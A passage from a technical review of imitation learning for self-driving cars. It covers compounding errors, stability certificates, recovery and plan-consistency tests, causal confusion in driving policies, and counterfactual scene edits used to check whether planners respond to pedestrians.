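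Their main result is a family of control problems in which the training error can be made small, but the error in execution is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the training error, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The growth is surprising because each system is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control.

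The result depends on three conditions. First, the developer learns only from recordings of the expert and doesn't know exactly how the system responds to commands. Second, the recordings contain almost no deviations in some directions. Third, the policy is simple, meaning its action varies smoothly with the current state, apart from any random noise, which must be the same in every state. The result applies to any learning algorithm, so offline reinforcement learning on the same recordings fails too.

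A one-variable example shows why. Suppose the deviation at each step is either 1.1 or −1.1 times the last one, plus whatever the policy adds. The expert always stays at zero deviation, so the recordings don't reveal the sign. Near zero, a smooth policy adds approximately $k$ times the deviation, so the multiplier becomes $1.1+k$ or $-1.1+k$. Choosing $k=-1.1$ cancels the error in the first case but more than doubles it at each step in the second, and no value of $k$ works for both. This system is unstable without control input, and the actual proof needs more dimensions to get the same conflict in a system that is stable without it.

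In simulations of their difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the execution error of behaviour cloning rose during training even as the validation error fell. Random commands worked better than any of the learned policies, because the system settled down by itself. A diffusion policy, which generates its action from random noise and so can vary its randomness from state to state, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. So did action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions before it takes another observation. With chunks of four or eight actions, the error no longer grew exponentially.

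Better data can also solve the problem. If the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states around the normal path, and the expert reliably corrects deviations, errors compound only to a limited extent even with plain behaviour cloning. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system can be unstable without control, the error can grow like $2^H$ in the worst case for any policy trained on expert recordings alone, including diffusion policies and policies with memory.

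These are worst cases, and a car fits neither type of system exactly. With the steering held straight and a small heading error, a car drifts out of its lane at a steady rate rather than correcting itself or diverging exponentially. The theorems therefore don't predict how fast a particular policy will go wrong, but they do show that closely imitating a stable driver doesn't guarantee a stable policy.

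It is also unclear how much the two better designs help on the road. Alpamayo-R1 generates its path from noise, and SparseDrive plans several seconds at once, which resembles chunking. But a car that replans nine times a second follows only the first part of each path before replacing it. The protective effect depends on how long the car follows a plan, so a stability test should use the same replanning rate as the released vehicle.

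### Ego history in a driving policy

Guo and colleagues applied the stability argument to a specific design choice, which is whether the policy should receive the car's own past movement. They split the traffic scene into the car's state $e_t$ and its context $c_t$, which includes the lanes and other road users, and approximate small deviations by a linear equation:

$$c_{t+1}=Ac_t+Be_t$$

If traffic tends to settle after a disturbance, $A$ shrinks deviations. A policy that computes the car's position from the context alone, $e_t=Kc_t$, then gives $c_{t+1}=(A+BK)c_t$. This is stable if $K$ is small enough, and ordinary training can favour small values. A policy that takes the car's own state and outputs a change in position gives $e_{t+1}=(1+K)e_t$ in one dimension. Making $K$ small in this case pushes the multiplier towards 1, where errors accumulate without correction.

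A policy that uses ego history can still be stable, but its stability is no longer guaranteed. For example, the second policy is stable with $K=-0.1$, which gives a multiplier of 0.9.

The experiments provide stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues trained policies on 100 hours of driving from the Lyft dataset, then tested them on 25-second scenes in a simulator where other road users followed their recorded paths. They counted a scene as off-road if the car strayed more than 2 m sideways from the human driver's path.

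| Ego history | Off-road scenes (%) | Scenes with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always included | 19.18 | 20.29 |
| Dropped half the time in training | 5.02 | 14.05 |
| Never included | 0.62 | 3.32 |

All three policies also received a deliberately blurred car position. Without the blurring, the policy with no ego history went off-road in 2.86% of scenes. More blurring reduced departures but made the ride rougher. Guo and colleagues suggest that history leads to errors that persist in one direction, while blurring produces small errors that alternate between the two sides of the path. This would fit the earlier comparison between constant and random errors.

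The policies in these tests received lanes and road users as lists of coordinates, not camera images. The other vehicles followed recordings, so the tests also did not check the assumption that human drivers will react and recover when the car disturbs them. The same recovery test is worth running on a camera-based policy, with and without ego history. Leaving ego history out of the input list may not fully remove that information, because consecutive images also show how the car is moving.

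### A stability certificate for steering

Stability can be proved for a small steering network. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained one to imitate model predictive control, which calculates the best sequence of steering commands over a short horizon, applies the first and then repeats the calculation. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units and needs much less computation than model predictive control.

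Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, $V(x)=x^{\mathsf T}Px$, which is like a measure of energy: zero when the car is exactly on its path and positive everywhere else. If $V$ falls at every step, the deviation dies out. The network's nonlinear units make this hard to check directly, so the proof relies only on the fact that each unit's slope lies between 0 and 1. It is then enough to show that the largest eigenvalue of one matrix is negative. Training includes a penalty that keeps this eigenvalue negative, and only networks that pass the check may drive during DAgger rounds.

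Vu and colleagues tested six networks on a small-scale car that followed an indoor track at 0.15 m/s. DAgger reduced the root-mean-square distance from the path for all three training methods, from 5.65 to 4.66 cm for plain behaviour cloning and from 4.30 to 3.88 cm for the best method. Even on this simple track, closer imitation didn't guarantee better driving. Behaviour cloning with DAgger matched the expert's steering most closely, with a mean error of 1.82 degrees, but it followed the path less accurately than a network with a mean steering error of 2.61 degrees, which averaged 3.94 cm from the path.

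All six networks passed the stability check, although their tracking errors ranged from 3.88 to 5.65 cm. The certificate shows that deviations die out in a linear model of the car, but it doesn't predict their size on the track. The proof also treats steering as a function of four quantities, which are the sideways and heading errors and their rates of change. The network on the car takes eight inputs, including road curvature and the previous steering command, and only the two errors appear in both. Vu and colleagues don't explain how the certificate carries over to that network.

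The car estimated its inputs from a camera, and the proof doesn't model errors in those estimates. This omission is decisive for an end-to-end policy, because an engineer proving stability would need a mathematical description of how the images change when the car moves ten centimetres to the left, on every street in the operational design domain. Even Kieto's small policy takes in 138,240 colour values at each step. A slight movement can also change the plan abruptly, by making a detector lose an object or by reversing the ranking of two candidate paths. Finally, the Lyapunov function has to be zero on a known reference path, but an end-to-end policy has to find its path from the images.

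A developer can still use such a proof for the controller that follows the policy's planned path. It would support the claim that the car stays within a certain distance of that path for the speeds and tyre conditions in the model. The developer needs testing to provide evidence that the plans themselves lead the car back to safety.

### A recovery test

Kieto proposed a recovery test for CARLA but hasn't run it. The car starts 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane centre, facing up to 30 degrees away from the lane direction. It recovers if, within five seconds and without a collision, it gets within 0.5 m and 5 degrees of the lane and stays there for a second. Kieto saw the policy return to the road after large deviations, though its training runs had started at most 0.25 m and 3 degrees off. These informal observations don't give a recovery rate.

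Three metres is nearly a whole lane, so the test should also include the smaller offsets that occur every day. The values below are reasonable starting points, which a developer should adjust to the vehicle and its operational design domain. The larger offsets are Kieto's.

| Disturbance | Values to try | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 m; then 1 to 3 m | Wind, ruts, the end of an evasive manoeuvre |
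| Heading | 2 and 5 degrees; then 15 and 30 | A swerve or skid |
| Speed | 10% and 20% too fast or too slow | Hills, late braking |
| Constant steering error | 0.2 and 0.5 degrees for the whole run | Misaligned wheels, crosswind |
| Random steering noise | The same sizes, changing at every step | Imprecise steering hardware |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 s | Slow computation, camera lag |

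For every disturbed run, the tester should make an undisturbed run of the same scene with the same random seed. The distance between the two runs over time corresponds to the incremental definition of stability. Three measurements summarise it:

- Recovery time is how long the difference takes to fall below a set tolerance and stay there. Kieto's half-metre is generous for a car with 0.8 m to spare.
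- Peak deviation is the largest distance reached, including any overshoot to the other side.
- Gain is the peak deviation divided by the size of the disturbance. For a constant steering error, its unit is metres per degree.

The tester can estimate $\rho$ from the shape of the recovery. If the difference halves every 0.7 seconds, it is multiplied by about 0.91 every tenth of a second. The gain should stay roughly constant as the disturbance increases. A sudden rise in gain, say between disturbances of 0.5 and 0.8 m, marks the edge of the region where the policy can recover, and the tester should add more runs around it.

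Delay needs its own test runs, because a policy that corrects errors quickly may tolerate less of it. Without delay, a policy that removes half the deviation every tenth of a second would settle at a deviation of only 4 cm, given the two-centimetre error from the recursion. But if each correction depends on where the car was 0.3 seconds earlier, the car swings further and further from side to side. A policy that removes a tenth of the deviation in the same time recovers more slowly but remains stable with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

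The tester should then repeat the runs on curves, at junctions and near other traffic. A half-metre offset on an empty straight road is harmless, but the same offset beside an oncoming lorry may leave no time to recover. Speed errors matter most behind another vehicle, where the gap has to recover as well. These runs need simulated drivers that react to the displaced car. (Wet roads and heavier loads, which distributionally robust imitation learning tries to allow for in training, come under robustness.)

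A recovery test displaces the car from its path, so the simulator must show what the cameras would see from the new position. CARLA can render any viewpoint. Reconstructions of real streets are more realistic, but they are least accurate away from the recorded path, where the test puts the car. A developer can use both and repeat a sample of the runs on a closed track. If the track results disagree with the simulator's, the simulated recovery rate shouldn't be relied on much.

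Testers should report results separately for each type and size of disturbance. If a policy recovers from a given disturbance in all 60 of 60 independent scenes, then by the rule of three its failure rate for that disturbance is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Sixty recoveries in a single scene are much weaker evidence.

### Consistency between successive plans

A policy may recover well from a push and still produce plans that jump about from one frame to the next. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) gives a simple measure of this for trajectory forecasts, and it works equally well for driving plans:

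$$\text{inconsistency}=\lVert \hat p_s(T)-\hat p_{s+1}(T-1)\rVert$$

Here $\hat p_s(T)$ is the position planned at step $s$ for $T$ steps ahead. One step later, the same moment is $T-1$ steps ahead, so both terms refer to the same time. The tester has to express both positions in fixed road coordinates, or the car's movement will look like a change of plan.

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) introduced a related measure for end-to-end planners, Trajectory Prediction Consistency, and MomAD, a planner that matches its candidate paths against its previous path. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports values on nuScenes of 1.04 m at four seconds, 1.31 m at five and 1.60 m at six, where lower is better. MomAD's values were 0.15, 0.14 and 0.01 m higher, so the improvement almost disappears at six seconds. These open-loop figures don't show how much a car using either system would sway on the road.

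Higher scores can come with less consistent plans. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describes a planner trained on many scored alternative paths as well as the one the human drove. Adding the alternatives raised the overall score from 50.80 to 56.13 on 450 difficult NAVSIM scenes and 5,462 rendered continuations of them. But on the continuations, extended comfort, the component that compares successive plans, fell from 70.6 to 32.3. The training scored each path separately, so it did not reward consistency between successive plans.

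How much this matters depends on what follows the plans. *Closing the Loop* (2025) examined forecasts of other road users with two conventional planners. When the forecasts jumped between different behaviours, one planner drove jerkily and had trouble finding a solution. The other, which prepared for several possible futures at once, was less sensitive. The jumps may arise when two forecasts are almost equally likely and keep swapping rank. The same could happen in an end-to-end policy that ranks candidate paths. If its plan alternates between stopping behind a parked van and passing it, the car may do neither properly.

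Consistency shouldn't count as evidence of stability, however. A policy that always plans to go straight is consistent but leaves the road at the first bend. A plan should also change sharply when a child runs into the road. The tester should therefore measure consistency in stretches where nothing relevant has changed, recording both the average distance between plans and how often the policy switches manoeuvres. Running the measurement in closed loop, with the controller that will be in the car, shows whether jumps in the plan affect the steering.

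### A steady return to the wrong path

A policy can be stable and still unsafe, because it may reliably return to a dangerous path after a disturbance. If the drivers in the training data passed parked cars with 30 cm to spare, a stable policy may return to that distance after every disturbance. The certificate for the small indoor car has the same limitation, because it would hold even if the reference path led into a wall. A policy that never moves the car would also score very well if deviation were the only measure.

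A recovery test also needs limits that don't depend on the policy, such as minimum distances to road edges and other road users, and a requirement to make progress. A disturbed run that closely matches the undisturbed run should still fail if both cut across a cycle lane.

Two runs can diverge widely at a junction even though both are safe. Suppose that in the undisturbed run a car turns ahead of an oncoming bus with plenty of room, but when the car arrives half a second late, it waits for the bus. The two runs may soon be 40 m apart, which looks like severe instability. The tester has to judge the safety of each run separately, and should add runs with delays between zero and half a second to check for the dangerous case, in which the car starts to turn, stops and blocks the path of the bus.

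## How a policy comes to rely on the wrong causes

A policy can recover from every push in a stability test and still brake for the wrong reason. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's action in the training data but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks of the same design learn from the same recordings of a person driving. Network A's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while network B's images have the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light stays off until the car brakes, so A never starts braking.

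The example is hypothetical, but some arithmetic shows why training wouldn't correct A. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds, and the camera records ten frames a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is right on 598 of the 600 frames in each minute, or 99.7%. It fails on the first frame after braking ends, when the light is still on, and, more seriously, on the first frame of braking, when the driver reacts to the pedestrian but the light is still off.

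### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues looked for this effect in five standard control tasks: MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. In the other version, it received random noise or the plain image instead. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

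All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower validation error but played worse.

For driving, de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment that Dequan Wang and others ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the policy the car's past positions improved its validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance it drove fell from 269 to 145, and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision counts varied too much (±2.6 and ±5.7) to be strong evidence alone. Guo and colleagues argued that past positions can also do harm by letting errors accumulate,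 so this pattern suggests causal confusion but doesn't prove it.

### Finding the causes by intervention

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. First they train one network to act as many policies, each of which uses a different subset of the inputs:

$$\pi_G(X)=f([X\odot G,\;G])$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that switches each input on or off. Training picks $G$ at random for each example. In the second stage, they find out which $G$ contains the true causes, in one of two ways:

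- In policy execution, the network drives or plays with one choice of $G$ at a time. A linear regression on the total rewards then estimates how much each input helps.
- In expert queries, the network acts with many choices of $G$, and the expert says what to do in the situations where those policies disagree most.

With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, about a billion for the 30 inputs used in Pong. The regression assumes that each input contributes separately, so there is no need to try every subset.

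On MountainCar and Hopper, both methods identified the true causes. Policy execution needed only tens of episodes, and the expert-query method needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, policy execution removed the whole effect of the extra number in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro. Expert queries didn't work on these games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

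Neither method transfers easily to a car, and the experiments did not include driving. Policy execution means letting bad policies drive, so it needs a simulator. Both methods also need each input to represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera images mix everything together, and the network used to separate the Atari images into distinct inputs itself reduced performance somewhat.

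### Copying and inertia

Real dashboards are easy to mask, but a car's previous action shows up in many other places. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe policies that simply repeat the last action, which they expect when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can work out past actions from what it observes. Driving meets both conditions, and *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that networks commonly learn to recover past actions even when these aren't an input. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), the expert brakes on seeing a pedestrian ahead, while the copying policy brakes late or not at all.

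*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) identified a related problem that affects stopped cars and called it the inertia problem. If a 30-second wait at a red light is recorded as 300 frames, the driver pulls away in only one of them. A policy that learns to stay stopped whenever the car is stopped is right on the other 299, but may never move again. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that policies suffer most from this problem when they receive the car's own speed or previous commands as input.

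A developer can use a hand-written rule to hide inertia without fixing the policy. *TransFuser* (2022) describes one that takes over if the car has not moved for 55 seconds, which is longer than a normal red light. The rule sets a target speed of 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds, with a separate safety check because creeping forward blindly would be dangerous. An assessor should therefore ask which rules were active during a closed-loop test and how often they moved the car.

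Reducing inertia can cause other failures. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, count a trip as an inertia failure if the car is almost stationary for at least 15 seconds before time runs out. They warn that a policy can lower this count by using more throttle, which makes collisions more likely. The inertia and collision rates are therefore meaningful only when read together.

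### The causal graph

Most of these cases fit a simple graph with three nodes: the scene context, the state that the policy perceives, and the plan. An arrow runs from the perceived state to the plan. The context has arrows to both, because being at a junction, for example, affects which objects are around and how the expert drives. The route from the perceived state back to the context and on to the plan is called a backdoor path, and it creates a correlation between the perceived state and the plan even where the state has no influence on the plan. In an example from *CausalVAD*, other vehicles brake mostly at junctions in the training data, so a policy may learn to slow at every junction, even an empty one, and may react late to a braking car elsewhere. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) starts from the same graph to audit finished planners.

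Ordinary imitation learns $P(\text{plan}\mid\text{scene})$, the expert's plans in recorded moments when the scene looked a certain way. The causal quantity is $P(\text{plan}\mid do(\text{scene}))$, what the expert would plan if somebody set the scene that way without changing the context. Writing $S$ for the scene feature, $Y$ for the plan and $Z$ for the context, the two are

$$P(Y\mid S=s)=\sum_z P(Y\mid S=s,Z=z)\,P(Z=z\mid S=s)$$

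$$P(Y\mid do(S=s))=\sum_z P(Y\mid S=s,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The backdoor adjustment formula weights each context by how common it is overall, rather than by how common it is when the feature is present.

Suppose a red light is ahead in 10% of recorded moments. The car in the next lane brakes in 80% of those moments and 5% of the others. The expert ignores that car and brakes in 90% of the red-light moments and 4% of the others. In the recordings, the expert brakes 59% of the time when the neighbouring car is braking and 6% when it isn't, so the neighbour's braking appears to be a strong reason to brake. The adjustment gives $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.04$, or 12.6%, whether or not the neighbour brakes, so the neighbour's braking has no effect on the expert's.

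A policy that also sees the traffic light doesn't need the neighbouring car, which adds no information once the light's colour is known. Training could still produce a policy that relies on the car's brake lights if they are easier to detect than a distant signal. The problem is harder when the expert reacted to something missing from the policy's inputs, such as a siren.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

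The adjustment needs recordings of every combination, including moments when the neighbour brakes while the light is green. The data contain no such moments if the neighbour brakes exactly when the light is red in every training environment. A policy that follows the neighbour and one that follows the light then give the same output on every frame, so their errors are identical on both the training data and held-out frames from the same environments. No amount of such data would distinguish them. Which policy the developer gets depends on the network and the training method.

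Statistical tests on the recordings can also fail to identify the true causes. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.654. Accounting for the previous state and action reduced these figures to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so a standard test would classify none of the three as a cause. The figures fell because the earlier state and action almost completely determine the current state, as they do for much of a driving scene.

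In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) note that recordings alone generally can't identify an expert's policy when hidden influences are present. They make the policy identifiable by assuming that the hidden noise adds to the action and is independent of its own values from a known number of steps earlier. Older history can then help separate the expert's intention from the noise. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, not driving.

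Samsami and colleagues kept only the learned variables whose past values improved predictions of the car's speed. This left two of 128, and they report over 75% less inertia and over 30% fewer collisions in CARLA. But their test finds the true causes only if the data includes everything that influences speed. A developer who relies on this assumption should state it in the safety case so that others can challenge it.

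### Removing history and recording gaze

The simplest training remedy is to withhold the inputs most likely to mislead, as Guo and colleagues did successfully with ego history. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, randomly dropping inputs during training helped less than intervention did, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. But withholding history also removes useful information, since a single image doesn't show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is walking. Wen and colleagues therefore use an adversarial training objective that targets only the previous action.

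Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use the expert's gaze to indicate which parts of the image matter. An eye tracker records where the expert looks, and training adds a penalty when the network's strongest internal responses lie elsewhere in the image:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{gaze}}$$

The argument for this assumes that the expert never looks at irrelevant things, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. They also say the method isn't designed to prevent copying over time.

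The GABRIL experiments used 71 minutes of driving on ten CARLA tasks chosen as the most likely to cause confusion. GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training set and 8.5% on unseen ones. The paper's headline figure of 76% means that GABRIL's gain over behaviour cloning was about 76% larger than the next best method's. These results come from one trained model per method, tested on 40 sampled routes of each kind, so the gain could shrink if the experiments were repeated.

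In the Atari tests that showed the previous action on the screen as a number, GABRIL reduced the harm from this cue, but the policy still responded to it. GABRIL beat behaviour cloning by an average of 27.1% over 15 games. However, a policy that ignored the number would score about the same with or without it, and GABRIL scored lower with it in 14 of the 15 games. In Phoenix, its score fell from 3,781 to 2,007.

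### Changing the training target

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute the problem to the human paths that the policy is trained to imitate. These paths wander from the lane centre because of habit, weather or imprecise steering, and the policy cannot account for the deviations. They therefore move the path's points onto the lane centreline that the network itself detects, where one is close enough. They also train the policy to choose the correct lane, and they penalise plans that overlap the predicted positions of other road users.

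On Bench2Drive, this raised the driving score from 42.35 for VAD to 78.08, and the success rate from 15.00% to 48.64%. The paper's baseline succeeded in 14.89% of merging and overtaking scenarios. The centreline target raised that rate to 25.35%, lane choice to 34.10% and the overlap penalty to 54.17%. The comfort score fell from 46.01 to 12.37.

These gains are large, and the method may well be worth using. But the overlap penalty directly trains the policy to avoid collisions, and a centreline target would reduce lane departures regardless of what the policy had learned about causes. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better causal reasoning without testing this by changing a cause and checking the policy's response.

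### CausalVAD's intervention on scene features

CausalVAD tries to apply the backdoor formula inside the network. Its developers ran a trained VAD over the training set and grouped its feature vectors into clusters: ten for objects, three for map elements and six for the motion of road users. The cluster centres stand in for the unknown contexts $Z$. New layers then estimate the part of each feature that these centres account for, and subtract a learned share of that part. The paper calls this an approximation of backdoor adjustment and doesn't claim to prove that it isolates causes.

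The comparison is with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD. The last two columns show the results when the testers set the speed input to zero.

| Measure | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD | VAD-tiny, speed zeroed | CausalVAD, speed zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes displacement error (m) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| nuScenes collision rate (%) | 0.44 | 0.11 | 4.02 | 1.20 |
| NAVSIM score (first version) | 80.5 | 87.2 | 47.1 | 58.1 |
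| Bench2Drive driving score | 42.73 | 49.83 | 12.09 | 18.05 |
| Bench2Drive success rate (%) | 14.18 | 19.42 | 2.27 | 4.54 |

CausalVAD is better in every row, but the table is weak evidence that it relies less on speed. Zeroing the speed multiplied its displacement error by 8.9, against 9.4 for VAD-tiny, and lowered its Bench2Drive score by slightly more (31.8 points against 30.6). It did degrade less when the testers set the speed to an unrealistic 100 m/s. In any case, speed is a legitimate input to a plan, so a policy should respond when it changes. The paper also describes VAD-tiny as having no ego-status input, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

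Another test in the CausalVAD paper adds noise to the features that describe other road users. CausalVAD's collision rate rose from 0.11% to 0.38%, while VAD-tiny's rose from 0.44% to 1.87%. The paper presents this stability as proof that the spurious links are gone. But other road users are a real cause of braking, and a policy that made little use of their features would also be stable under this noise.

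The closed-loop gain is uncertain because reported scores for the baseline, VAD-tiny, differ widely. Huang and colleagues list its Bench2Drive score as 34.28, while CausalVAD reports 42.73 from its own reproduction. This 8.5-point difference is larger than CausalVAD's gain of 7.1 points.

### From a better score to the right causes

CausalVAD also detects objects better than VAD-tiny, with a mean average precision of 30.46 against 27.37, and has 4.7 million more parameters. Either difference could improve driving without reducing the policy's reliance on spurious cues. A useful control would be the same network with random vectors in place of the cluster centres. If most of the gain remained, the causal explanation would be much weaker.

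Even with a perfect control, an average score is weak evidence of which causes a policy relies on when a spurious cue still works in most test scenes. Suppose the cue agrees with the true cause in 98% of scenes, and a policy that follows the cue handles 95% of those scenes correctly and 10% of the rest, for an average of 93.3%. If better perception raises the first figure to 97% and leaves the second unchanged, the average rises to 95.3%, though the policy relies on the cue as much as before. A policy that used the true cause and handled 94% of the scenes in each group would then rank below the one that follows the cue.

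Language models don't remove this ambiguity. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is unclear whether their better closed-loop results come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language, and that standard driving metrics can't distinguish the two.

An assessor can ask for results, separate from the average, on scenes where either the cue or the cause appears without the other. If the recordings contain too few such scenes, someone has to create more, as Yang and colleagues did by removing pedestrians from recorded scenes.

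## Testing causes by editing the scene

Recordings almost never show the same moment twice, once with a pedestrian and once without. A tester can create the missing version with a counterfactual edit, which changes one element of a scene and keeps everything else fixed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an object that should affect the plan, such as a pedestrian in the car's path, and a change that shouldn't, such as a slight colour tint.
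2. Make each edit on its own copy of the recording, leaving the speed, route command and other inputs alone.
3. Check both copies with a detector that isn't part of the policy. It should no longer find the removed pedestrian, but it should still find her in the tinted copy.
4. Run the policy on the original and on both copies, with the same random seed.
5. Measure how far the plan moved each time, and whether it moved in a safer direction.

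If the policy responds to the pedestrian, it will brake or steer in the original image and carry on when she is removed, and the tint will barely change its plan. A policy that ignores pedestrians gives the same plan for all three images. If the plan changes after both edits, the policy may be sensitive to any change in the image, and a tester who had only removed the pedestrian could mistake this for a response to her.

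### Deleting road users from a list

An earlier form of the test needed no image editing. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested motion forecasters, networks that predict a vehicle's path from a map and a list of nearby road users. A road user can be removed by deleting its entry from the list, which leaves no trace. Five people watched each recording and marked every road user that might have influenced the recording car. A road user counted as causal if even one person marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were causal, and a quarter of those were marked by only one person, so people often disagreed about causes.

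Deleting every road user that doesn't influence the car shouldn't change the car's predicted path. When these road users were deleted, the average error of the forecaster MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m. But the error in individual scenes changed by an average of 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error, because increases in some scenes mostly cancelled out decreases in others. Across six trained forecasters, the average per-scene change was between 25% and 38%. Testers should therefore report the change scene by scene as well as the change in the average.

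The number of deletions also matters. Averaged over all the forecasters, deleting every irrelevant road user changed the error by 0.131 m, but deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were causal ones changed it by 0.051 m. Deleting the causal ones changed it by 0.145 m. So the forecasters gave more weight to the causal road users, and part of the 0.131 m may come from scenes that were emptier than any in training. Some forecasts also stopped following the road layout after the deletions, which suggests that the networks had been inferring the road's position from other vehicles.

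Distance from the recorded path was a poor measure of the response, because in 42.7% of scenes, deleting the causal road users brought the forecast closer to the path the car actually took. Deleting one road user at a time can also miss causes. If two pedestrians block the road, the car should stop for either, so removing one shouldn't change the plan. A tester should remove everything that calls for the same reaction, or choose scenes where only one thing does.

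### Removing a pedestrian from an image

For an end-to-end policy, the pedestrian has to be removed from the camera images. Yang and colleagues, discussed earlier, call their method the Check-Up. They locate the pedestrian using the dataset's annotated 3D box, then one network traces her outline and another fills the gap with plausible background. If the policy also uses LiDAR, a laser range sensor, they delete the laser points inside the box. For the irrelevant change, they use a "night-style" edit, a fixed formula that darkens the image, mutes its colours, and adds a blue tint and noise.

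An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after removal, and in 89.9% after the night-style edit. Yang and colleagues also pasted painted patches onto empty road to measure how much the painting itself shifted the plans. The shift was 5–17% as large as the shift from removing a pedestrian.

A detector trained to find people won't detect a shadow left behind when a person is erased from the scene. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate the output of three removal tools. ObjectClear, which can also erase shadows, reflections and glare, averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. Manalu and colleagues edited every camera view and every frame in which the object appeared, and rejected edits that left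 a clue behind, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail light.

Adding an object is harder than removing one, because the new object needs the right size, position, lighting and contact with the ground. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of roadside camera scenes, the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but 76.7% of insertions. The edit also has to make sense in the scene, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) uses a detector and a language model to write editing instructions that add a pedestrian only where there is a crosswalk.

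One test in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) leaves the images unchanged, describes a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and prompts the policy for a path. This shows how a vision-language-action model handles a hypothetical, but not whether it would detect a real pedestrian.

### How far the plans moved

The Check-Up covers six released policies. LTF (a camera-only relative of TransFuser), DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 are planners without a language model. DiffusionDriveV2 also uses LiDAR. SimLingo, which learned to drive in CARLA, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models.

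At each time step $t$, let $x_t$ be the car's planned position for the original image, $r_t$ its planned position with the pedestrian removed and $n_t$ its planned position under the night-style edit. Two average distances, over the $T$ steps in the first 2.5 seconds, show how far each edit moved the plan:

$$F=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-r_t\rVert$$

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-n_t\rVert$$

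Yang and colleagues call $F$ faithfulness and $I$ interference. If a policy responds to the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, $F$ should be much larger than $I$ when she is in its path.

A large $F$ could also mean that the plan moved towards her. Yang and colleagues therefore count a response as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least half a metre and its average clearance increased by at least half a metre. Where they had a night-style plan for comparison, $F$ also had to exceed $I$.

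In most of the 246 NAVSIM scenes the recorded car was standing still, and a plan to stay put was usually correct. Yang and colleagues therefore ran each scene again with the speed input set to 4 and 8 m/s, which gave 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed. In 787 of these, the policy needed to react, because the plan it made without the pedestrian in view came within 1 m of where she would be. Only 15 of the 787 (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. The median change in clearance was no more than 3 cm for any policy.

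When plans moved, they didn't reliably move in the right direction. Of the 121 cases with a clear displacement, clearance rose in 43 and fell in 42. SimLingo's plan moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. DiffusionDrive reacted rarely, but usually in the right direction.

### The five exams

Yang and colleagues then built five measures, which they call exams, on a set of nuScenes frames with pedestrians nearby:

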